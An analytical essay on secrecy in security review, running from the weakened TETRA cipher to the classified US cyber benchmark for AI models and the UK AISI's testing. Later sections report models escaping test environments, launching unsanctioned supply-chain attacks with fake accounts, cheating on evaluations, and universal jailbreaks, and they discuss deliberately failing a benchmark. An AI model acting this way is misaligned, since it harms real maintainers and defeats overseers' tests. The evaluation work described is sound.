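Murgatroyd also thinks that 32 bits was probably enough protection 25 years earlier, which is hard to believe. In 1993 the Skipjack panel used DES, which has 17 million times as many keys as a 32-bit cipher, as its benchmark for a cipher that nobody had shown they could break. One processor of the panel's Cray supercomputer could perform 89,000 Skipjack encryptions a second. TEA1 is a different cipher, but at that speed anyone with a similar machine could have tried every 32-bit key in about 13 hours. According to the website Crypto Museum, Midnight Blue later broke TEA1 on a laptop from 1998.

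### Who knew about it

The cryptographers who designed TEA1 knew about the shortened key, and some of them worked for governments. Murgatroyd says that the ETSI group responsible for TETRA learned of it only when it received the finished algorithm. Manufacturers also knew, and an ETSI spokeswoman told Zetter that they could have advised their customers. But customers had no right to see the algorithm, and sellers had little reason to tell them that the advertised 80-bit key was effectively only 32 bits long. Meijer and colleagues think that hostile governments probably already had the design. They also learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had received TEA1 from an anonymous source and found the same weakness, but did not plan to publish it.

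Export controls made TEA1 weak, and secrecy kept buyers from working around the weakness. If ETSI had published the algorithm in 1995, many buyers outside Europe would still have been unable to get anything stronger. But cryptographers would almost certainly have noticed the shortened key within days, and a pipeline company could then have added a second layer of encryption or sent its most sensitive commands another way. Zetter suggested to Murgatroyd that ETSI could have kept the design private and still told buyers how strong the key was. Murgatroyd's only explanation for not doing so was that the algorithms were private.

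A panel like Skipjack's, with five cleared reviewers, five weeks and permission to report in public, would have caught the problem too, since Meijer and colleagues describe the weakening as obvious to anyone who has seen the algorithm. Zetter suggested a similar arrangement for the future, and Murgatroyd could see nothing wrong with it. ETSI would keep its algorithms secret but let reviewers publish any flaws after a fixed period for repairs.

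Secrecy was less clearly to blame for TETRA's other flaws. Midnight Blue reported five vulnerabilities in all, and Murgatroyd argues that all except the one in TEA1 concerned the published protocol, not the secret algorithms. He is right about the most serious of these, a fault in how radios keep time that can expose messages whichever cipher they use. Anyone could have found it from public documents. But only someone who had the algorithms could have found two lesser flaws, in how the system hides users' identities and agrees on keys.

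The timing fault went unreported for more than two decades even though the relevant documents were public. Meijer and colleagues speculate that the secrecy around TETRA discouraged researchers from studying any of it, and the equipment was also hard to obtain. This explanation is plausible but difficult to test, since outsiders overlook faults in fully open systems too.

### Later findings and ETSI's decision to publish

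Users who needed more protection could add end-to-end encryption, which keeps a message scrambled from one radio to another. Murgatroyd and Midnight Blue both recommended this, although Midnight Blue warned that it could not vouch for products it had been unable to examine.

In 2025 the same researchers found that one end-to-end encryption option reduces a 128-bit key to 56 bits. Intelligence agencies and special forces use end-to-end encryption, according to iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms*. An article quoted in Schneier's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (2025) says it is unclear who uses this version or whether they know about the reduction. In heise online's *Digital public authority radio*, Murgatroyd responded that suppliers and customers choose the algorithm and key length between them and that ETSI has no influence over the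 choice.

The weak cipher, TEA1, can also expose a police force that chose a stronger one, if a neighbour's radios use it. The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) explains that some networks use the same network key for several ciphers, so an eavesdropper who recovers the key through TEA1 can read traffic encrypted with TEA2 or TEA3. The researchers also found that ETSI's fix for the timing fault did not work, which outsiders could discover only because the details were by then open to inspection.

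In 2022 ETSI had introduced three new ciphers, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, and its board agreed to keep them secret on grounds of national security. In October 2023 its TETRA committee agreed unanimously to publish all seven TEA ciphers, at a meeting that included users, manufacturers and governments. ETSI (2023) explained that secret algorithms had been common practice in the early 1990s, but that governments now relied on public ones such as AES, the American standard. It added that scrutiny of a public algorithm could uncover flaws before it was widely deployed.

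By then Midnight Blue had already released three of the old ciphers, so ETSI gave up no secrecy by publishing those. It did give up secrecy by publishing the new ones, and outsiders soon began to discuss them. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* notes parallels to TEA1's shortened key in TEA4 and in the new TEA7, but considers it debatable whether "backdoor" is the right word.

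Openness can also clear a design of suspicion. Midnight Blue had noticed an odd lookup table in TEA3, which police forces outside Europe use. Murgatroyd asked British government cryptographers about it, and they told him it was harmless. That did not reassure Zetter, since a government might want to keep a weakness for itself. Gregor Leander, a professor at Bochum, then examined the table and thought it badly made but saw no practical way to exploit it. His conclusion was much the same as the government's, but other cryptographers could check his analysis.

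### Disclosure before repair

Publishing a flaw in a cipher can help attackers before anyone has repaired it, and TETRA's users had reason to worry about this. Nobody can fix TEA1 without making it incompatible with existing radios, so an operator has to move a whole network to another cipher at once, and some operators are not allowed to buy a stronger one. Those operators were probably worse off after the publication, at least against criminals who would never have extracted the algorithm themselves.

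Midnight Blue delayed publishing its findings to limit the damage. It told the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre in December 2021 and worked with ETSI, manufacturers and government agencies on repairs. They first agreed to keep the findings confidential for a year, then extended the period to the summer of 2023. The researchers held back one algorithm until December 2023 at the request of some of those affected. ETSI had revised its standard by October 2022, but some older radios will never receive the updates.

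The danger to users justifies such a delay, but not the earlier decades of silence. Customers kept buying TEA1 radios during those decades, which increased the number that would eventually need replacing. Murgatroyd told Zetter that he knew of no attacks on TETRA. That offers little reassurance, because an eavesdropper leaves no trace and an intelligence agency would not announce its success.

The choice is harder for a government that discovers an attack on a widely used cipher. If it tells everyone to move to a newer cipher as soon as possible but does not publish the attack, outsiders cannot check how serious the danger is or work out which systems to replace first.

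Such a government would have a stronger case for silence than ETSI did, because it would at least have told people what to do, and replacing a widely used cipher can take years. Publishing the attack could also do harm that a later fix would not undo, because an eavesdropper may have stored old messages in the hope of reading them one day. But a withheld attack may not stay secret for long. Two groups of researchers separately noticed TEA1's weakness, and AI models, whose cyber abilities the US government now measures with a classified test, may make such rediscoveries more common. Meanwhile, a network operator told only to hurry might reasonably do more urgent work first. The government could give operators better grounds to act, without immediately giving attackers the method, by showing the attack to a few cleared cryptographers from outside government and setting a date for publication.

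## The classified US government test for AI models

The NSA, which kept the design of Skipjack secret for five years, is now in charge of a secret test for AI models. The best models can find weaknesses in software and write programs to exploit them, which is useful for both defending networks and breaking into them. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at this. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs officials to measure such abilities before a model's release.

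### What the order provides

In section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the president gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks, 60 days to develop a classified "benchmarking process". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to score models. The agencies also had to choose the level of cyber ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time.

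The director of the NSA makes the decision, but must consult the White House's cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. The scope of the decision isn't quite clear. The sentence granting this power comes straight after the one about the threshold, so it may cover only the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to cover the verdict on each model as well.

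Officials are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", a phrase the order doesn't define. They could send a developer an account of every task, only a yes or no, or nothing. Hickok expects participating companies to learn how their own models did, but she thinks some of the people who built a model may never hear the result because they lack security clearances.

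The order also called for a framework for dealings between developers and the government. A developer that takes part can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", who get the model before the general public, and it can help choose those partners. A partner might be a company that runs critical infrastructure, which could use this early access to fix its own weaknesses before criminals can use the model to find them.

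All of this is formally voluntary. Section 3 gives nobody authority to require a licence or advance clearance for a model, so a dangerous model could escape review if its developer declined to take part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the government has pressured developers in other ways. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a filing in a lawsuit over the framework, describes a directive the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June under its export-control powers. Within ninety minutes, Anthropic had suspended worldwide access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the public version of the same model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

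On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, initially offered its new GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the scheme is voluntary in name only. That may be too strong, since both events came before officials had finished the framework, but a company deciding whether to take part would still have them in mind.

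The test covers only cyber capability, so a model could ignore its operators' instructions or help someone make a biological weapon without coming near the threshold.

Classification applies to the test, not the models. A company still owns its model and may describe and sell it even if the NSA finds that it is covered. Outsiders can therefore study the model once it is on sale, much as Matt Blaze could study the Clipper chip without knowing how Skipjack worked. They can run their own hacking tests on it, but they can't compare the results with the NSA's.

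### What is known of the framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by its 1 August deadline, but would not say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials presented the final version to a group of companies. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that officials let nobody scan or photograph it, so the companies have to work largely from memory.

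Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Closed models stay on computers belonging to their developer or its partners, unlike open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the government would hold the model in secure storage, restrict which employees could use it and keep detailed logs. Officials from several agencies would take part.

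If those people remember it correctly, this definition doesn't match the order, which uses cyber ability as its criterion and makes no exception for open models. Under this definition, an open model could have hacking skills well above the NSA's threshold and still not be reviewed. But an early warning would be most useful for an open model, because nobody can recall the model after release.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. This timing saves the government from testing unfinished work, but it leaves little time to correct a fault and doesn't address accidents during development. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review in the last month before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.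 According to Axios' sources, the framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

The secrecy may also reduce participation in the scheme. Semafor found people in the industry who worried that companies outside the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. It is hard to tell how many have volunteered. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

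### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued the agencies on 1 September. It wanted the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not the benchmark or the threshold. It argued that none of the material it requested was classified. It had good reason to think so, because the order does not call for a classified framework, and the White House official who announced the framework's completion had said that being unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it.

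In September the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out almost everything, and learned little except that two of the president's technology advisers were involved. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record in a court filing of 15 September. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four agencies that it was withholding 60 pages in full.

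The 60 pages are therefore the government's answer to a narrower request, not the rest of the 132. The two sets may overlap, but not completely, because the withheld messages run up to 17 September, after Marcus had published the first release. The public has not obtained any of the framework's text from either set.

The October letter came with an index that describes each record without revealing it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small AI news site, gives the index's contents.

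| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; privileged government communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

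The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused to release the information despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for refusing.

The national security ground is puzzling, because that exemption protects only properly classified information. Either the White House official was wrong in August or somebody has classified the framework since. American classification rules allow an agency to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and with a senior official's personal involvement. The letter says disclosure would cause "grave damage", which is not the wording for any of the three classification levels. The other exemptions don't depend on classification, so the government could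 lose this argument and still withhold the framework.

Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework. The secrecy also harms safety in practice. A hospital cannot find out whether its software supplier is a trusted partner, so it cannot tell whether anyone has used the new model to look for security flaws in that software before criminals do.

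### Reasons to keep the test secret

Hiding the benchmark is much easier to justify than hiding the framework. A developer that had the tasks could train a model on them, and a high score would then reflect memory rather than skill. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but here a company in a hurry might prefer a low one to avoid the government's 30 days. It could train the model to fail those tasks while leaving its hacking skills otherwise intact.

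Hickok criticizes the order but accepts another reason for secrecy. Adversaries could use a published benchmark to work out which methods of attack the government can detect. The tasks may also involve unpatched weaknesses in real software, and publishing those would help attackers directly.

These reasons apply much less to how the test works than to its tasks and answers. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the tasks resemble a cipher's key, since the NSA can replace any that leak, while the method resembles the cipher's design, which should remain secure even if it becomes public. The agency could publish what kinds of skill it tests, how many attempts a model gets, how much computing power the model may use, and how staff confirm that each task is possible, without revealing any tasks. Publishing the threshold is riskier because a company might aim to score just below it, though it would struggle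 to do so precisely without seeing the tasks.

Civilian testers also withhold data without classifying it. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new service from NIST, the US standards agency, that will grade models on exclusive data. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tested models before release under voluntary agreements and published some of its assessments. Hickok writes that within days of the order, the administration asked the centre to stop issuing those reports, so outsiders lost a public source of comparison just as the secret test began. Even NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, the Congressional Research Service notes.

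### Who could find a mistake

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Liu argues that no qualified outsider is in a position to catch an error. Hickok adds that the order includes no unclassified summary for Congress and no role for GAO, the congressional auditor that once investigated the Navy's reactor laboratories.

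The NSA has to consult other agencies, and several reportedly take part in the reviews. Their staff could notice a mistake, but the agencies all answer to the president, who has made the scheme a signature policy, and the order doesn't require anyone to check the benchmark itself.

Skipjack's secret design stood up well when outsiders saw it, which is a reason not to assume that the NSA will get the test wrong. But the agency relied on related ciphers itself, and its motives for this test are more mixed. It would suffer if a model it had passed as harmless helped an enemy break into American government systems. It also gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign computers, so early access to the best hacking models is valuable to it for reasons unrelated to safety. Its deputy director says that it wants access to "all" models, so it might be tempted to set the threshold low.

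Protect Democracy makes a related complaint about wasted effort. Within about six weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and two independent evaluators had published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Other researchers could start on fixes, but they could not know whether the government's review covered the same failure or whether their fixes would conflict with its requirements.

Nobody outside government has reported an error in the NSA's test, but this is weak evidence that the test is sound, because almost nobody outside government could have found an error.

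### An invented error

Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, the threshold is 60 successes, and each task requires the model to break into a computer through a known weakness. A technician then rebuilds the test computers, and an automatic update repairs the weakness in 20 of them. No model can now complete those 20 tasks.

A company submits a new model, which breaks into 54 of the other 80 computers:

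- Score on the faulty test: 54 out of 100, below the threshold
- Success rate on the tasks that work: 54 ÷ 80 = 67.5 per cent
- Likely score on a repaired test: about 67 or 68, well above the threshold

The last figure assumes that the 20 broken tasks were no harder than the rest. Even if they were much harder, the model would have needed to solve only 6 of them to reach 60. Instead, the NSA tells the company that the model isn't covered, and the company puts it on sale at once, so utilities and hospitals get it on the same day as criminals.

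The NSA's staff could easily miss the fault. They see 20 tasks that every recent model has failed, as they would expect of the hardest tasks in the set. The people who wrote the tasks might recognize the fault, but they have moved to other projects and no longer have a need to know the results.

An engineer at the company would probably spot the problem within minutes if she could read the record of her model's attempts, because the model would keep reporting that the software was already up to date. Even the score alone might make her suspicious if the model had scored nearly 70 per cent on the company's own tests. But she sees the score or the record only if officials consider it appropriate.

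She also has little reason to complain about an error that saves her company a month. If the fault had pushed the score up instead, perhaps because some answers had leaked online, the company would have protested. Feedback from developers alone would therefore tend to correct errors that make the test too strict and leave those that make it too lenient. Researchers with no stake in the result are the most likely to report a lenient test, but they have no access to the test.

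A careful team could catch this fault while keeping the test secret, by having a skilled person complete every task after each rebuild. Openness would not guarantee that somebody noticed it either, as the long-overlooked timing fault in TETRA shows. But an outside check here would have needed only one cleared expert with a list of the tasks that no model had solved and permission to try a few of them.

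### Assessors from federal research centres

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which are private organisations that do long-term research for a government sponsor. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that their independence lets them give objective analysis while staying close to an agency's needs. Liu names four candidates: MITRE's national security centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have secure buildings and technical staff.

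Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to the federal scheme for approving cloud computing services, in which independent assessors examine a service and officials then decide whether to authorise it.

The centres would be independent of the developers, but less independent of the NSA. They depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre. A team that relies on an agency for next year's contract may hesitate to tell it that a fifth of its test is broken. At least one assessor should come from a university or a centre with another sponsor.

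To catch errors in the test, assessors would also need access to its tasks and the results of earlier models, and the freedom to question its threshold. In the cloud scheme, assessors check a product against a standard that somebody else has written. An assessor who did the same here would run the invented benchmark on the new model, get 54 as the NSA did, and confirm the mistake. The reviewer at the invented gas plant was in a similar position when she correctly certified the steel.

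Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers both manageable. Checking the benchmark would take less time than checking every model, because assessors could do it just once or twice a year. They could do this between submissions, so it would not use any of the 30 days.

Even thorough assessors might have little influence if they could only advise, like the outsiders who review the Navy's reactors. They would have more if they could publish a short unclassified verdict, as the Skipjack panel did. Theirs would state whether the tasks worked and whether the NSA had fixed the faults they found. A friendly government with its own testers could offer another opinion, though American officials have asked companies to withhold new models from Britain's testers.

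Liu's other proposal would need no clearances. NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. A water company, for example, could then check whether it qualified and apply. The government would not have to reveal any of the test's tasks or the names of any company's customers.

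## The US request to keep new AI models from British testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is an obvious source of a second opinion on American tests. The British government set it up in November 2023 to test the most advanced AI models, often before release. No law requires companies to give it access, but it had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a parliamentary answer by the minister Kanishka Narayan, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that he told Parliament in July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were all giving AISI their main models before release. Within three months, the White House had reportedly asked two of those companies to stop.

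### The request and its reversal

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that only approved partners could use. The company said it was limiting access to "a set of US organisations" and promised to work with the US government on extending access to other countries. A week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had let American organisations vet the model but had not given it to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

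On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

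A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, and both companies declined to comment. They had launched three more models on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering these too.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed course after lobbying by Narayan, and that AISI would again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

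The evidence for the request and its reversal comes from press reports that rely mostly on unnamed sources. The public statements are Anthropic's announcement, the Cabinet Office's reply and an acknowledgement by AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

It is also unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it did, and dates the request to September. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) gives the same account but dates the request to late September. That would be too late to explain the decision, because Anthropic launched the model on 1 September and the press reported about a week later that AISI had not received it. No report gives the exact day of the request. Anthropic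 may have acted on an earlier conversation with officials, or out of caution after the export-control directive it received in June. The official's mention of a standing policy is also a little puzzling, because AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Both can be true only if American testers had already finished with Astra, or if officials applied the policy loosely.

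AISI has since tested a newer OpenAI model. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which AISI published on 1 December, describes tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. Disabling them would normally require the developer's help, so OpenAI has evidently continued to cooperate with AISI, though not necessarily by giving it access before release.

### ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards

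How much a delay harms safety depends on what the testers would have found in that time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the most detailed account of AISI's work with a developer. It concerns ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer for its user. From May 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards meant to prevent biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent, and later those of GPT-5.

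OpenAI gave the testers much more access than customers get. The testers had prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some of the usual guardrails, and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off particular safeguards on request, so that AISI could test the others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts.

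AISI was looking mainly for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many harmful requests. When AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI corrected product settings that had let harmful material pass without moderation, fixed its policy enforcement, and retrained some of the classifiers that detect dangerous content. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

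This account is OpenAI's own and gives no success rates from before and after the repairs, so nobody can calculate how much safer the product became. Some of the faults would also have been very hard to find without AISI's special access. Still, the account describes specific repairs to a product that OpenAI was about to sell to millions of people. At one meeting a week, starting a month late without postponing the release would have meant about four fewer rounds of attack and repair, and customers would have received the product with any faults those rounds would have uncovered.

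### GPT-6 Astra and unsanctioned attacks

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra's conduct rather than its safeguards. Several AI models had recently attacked real organisations after being told only to complete a cybersecurity test. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute checked, before Astra's release, whether it would do the same. AISI used other AI models to simulate the whole scenario, so nothing Astra did could reach a real computer. It also turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity, to see what Astra would attempt without them.

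In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. Astra did this in 29.2 per cent of the simulations, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). It created fake identities and submitted malicious code to simulated open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. AISI found a higher rate of unsanctioned attacks in Astra than in two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

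OpenAI had found the opposite trend. In its own test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for quoting these figures but leaving out independent findings that suggested the reverse.

The difference is unlikely to be due to luck. If Astra had misbehaved in OpenAI's test at the rate AISI found, the chance of seeing no case in 20 independent runs would have been 0.708²⁰, or about one in a thousand. The tests must have differed in their scenarios or in what counted as a violation. A developer's tests may also be easier to pass than an outsider's because they resemble the situations it trained the model on. Neither figure measures how often the public version would misbehave, since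 AISI had disabled some of the model's protections.

It is unclear whether OpenAI changed anything because of AISI's result. It released the model with classifiers and monitoring, and its log of revisions to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) up to 29 September does not mention the British findings. But on 9 September OpenAI did add a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. AISI's simulations illustrate why the warning was needed.

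### Mythos 5 and the July incident

One of the real attacks that prompted the Astra simulations happened during AISI's own testing. In July 2026 the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, giving them access to the open internet and disabling some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 runs, or about 8 per cent, in which a model took unauthorised action on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

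The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. But the activity had started on 25 July, according to a passage from the technical report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. AISI's security team noticed it only on 28 July and contained it about an hour later.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the challenge in simulation to find out why the model had done this (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, but its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

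This is useful to every developer, because bad behaviour in a test is easy to dismiss if the model knew it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway. Anthropic analysed the incident itself, but the clearest changes were at AISI, which tightened the isolation and monitoring of its tests.

### What American testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart to AISI, also has wide access to new models. By May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). If CAISI would have found everything that AISI found, holding models back from the British would do little harm to safety.

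The two institutes both tested ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and OpenAI's account allows a comparison.

| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Could an attacker take control of the agent? | Could a user get help with biological misuse? |
| Access | Early access to the product, then the released version | Safeguard prototypes, less restricted models and the monitors' reasoning |
| Findings | Two new security flaws | More than a dozen vulnerability reports |
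| Repairs | Within one business day | Repeated changes from May to August |

The flaws CAISI found could have let an attacker control the computer session the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's staff at first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless. They then combined expertise in ordinary software and AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time.

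OpenAI describes no fault that both institutes reported, which is evidence that two teams with different skills covered more of the product than either did alone. It doesn't show that the Americans would have missed the biological faults, because they were looking for something else, and CAISI had been evaluating OpenAI's models for chemical and biological dangers for more than a year. One larger American team might have covered as much, but in 2025 the second team already existed and the US government was happy to work with it. That September, NIST, which houses CAISI, described the centre's work with OpenAI and Anthropic as a partnership with AISI.

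A fairer test would have both teams search separately for the same kind of fault. This would also allow an estimate of how many faults neither had found, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists:

- Share of the second team's faults that the first team also found: 6 ÷ 10 = 60 per cent
- Estimated total, if the first team finds 60 per cent of all faults: 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20
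- Faults found by at least one team: 12 + 10 − 6 = 16
- Estimated faults still undiscovered: 20 − 16 = 4

The estimate is too low if some faults are hard for anyone to find, because both teams will tend to miss the same ones. But a single tester can't make even this rough estimate.

The institutes have tested several models jointly, including OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Because they published joint results, it is hard to tell what each would have missed alone.

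The American government's main test may not have been enough to produce the 2026 findings. Executive Order 14409 directs officials to measure a model's cyber capabilities, whereas AISI measured how Astra and Mythos 5 behaved when nobody had authorised an attack. A model could score just as highly on the NSA's benchmark whether or not it respected limits. CAISI may have run other tests on these models, but outsiders cannot check because the administration had reportedly asked it to stop issuing its assessments.

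AISI's publications can help the Americans test their methods too. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models that cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations. It has also found that standard limits on computing power change how capable a model appears. NSA staff can read this work and check whether their benchmark has the same problems, even though AISI cannot inspect the benchmark. But British openness has limits. When asked in January 2026 which companies had provided models before release, Narayan said the government does not give a running commentary on its testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

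### The case for a first look at home

The United States has a serious security reason for its request. Anyone with a model that is very good at hacking might find weaknesses nobody knew about. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a private company that tests AI models, reports that Astra discovered a serious flaw in a widely used open-source database and worked out how to exploit it. Irregular withheld the details because some systems might still be vulnerable. If American agencies have the model first, they can look for such flaws in their own networks while fewer people can exploit them.

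AISI accepts a version of this argument. It describes the months before open models catch up with closed ones as "preparation time" for defenders. A government could reasonably want some preparation time before a closed model goes to anyone abroad, including allies. British intelligence agencies might find a new weakness in American software useful, and each additional tester gives spies another place to steal from. The July incident also shows that testers can lose control of a model.

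But many of the weaknesses are in software that is also used outside the US. British hospitals and banks may use the same database as American ones, and an open-source project releases its fixes to everyone at once. An American agency could secure its own installation early, but the British ones would stay exposed until somebody told them or the maintainers. Keeping a model from AISI also does not stop anyone from stealing it from the developer. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the companies' security would not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models.

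The argument also covers only part of what AISI does. Testing a model's biological safeguards does not involve searching American networks for flaws, and neither does running simulations in which every target is imaginary. The reported request applied to whole models, although the White House could have asked AISI to postpone only its search for new software flaws, or to report any it found to American officials first, and allowed the other tests to start.

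A short delay would probably do little damage. But if AISI had to wait for the US government's full 30 days and the developer then released the model immediately, the British testers would have no time with it before its public release. Both governments could instead test at the same time, so that the US would keep its 30 days and AISI could still test before release. The official's remark that these are American companies explains why the US government was able to insist on going first, but not why that would make anyone safer.

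### What classification would change

Political pressure explains this episode better than secrecy does. Nobody classified the models. Anthropic provided Mythos 5.1 to approved customers, and OpenAI sold Astra and published a long document about its dangers. As far as the reports show, the companies received a request, not an order, and could have shared their models with AISI without revealing a government secret. But the June directive to Anthropic had given them reason to be cautious.

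The effect on AISI was nevertheless similar to that of a compartment. Its staff had the skill to find faults, and the developer could have repaired them, but officials in another organisation had decided that AISI did not yet need access. Those officials would have struggled to judge how the delay would affect safety, because they could not know what the testers would find.

Classification would have made the request harder to challenge. In this case, an official explained it to a newspaper, the British minister Narayan lobbied against it, and the press reported a reversal 17 days after the first report. If the request had been classified, the official could have faced prosecution for discussing it. Narayan might still have heard of it through government channels, but members of Parliament and outside researchers would not have known about it and so could not have objected.

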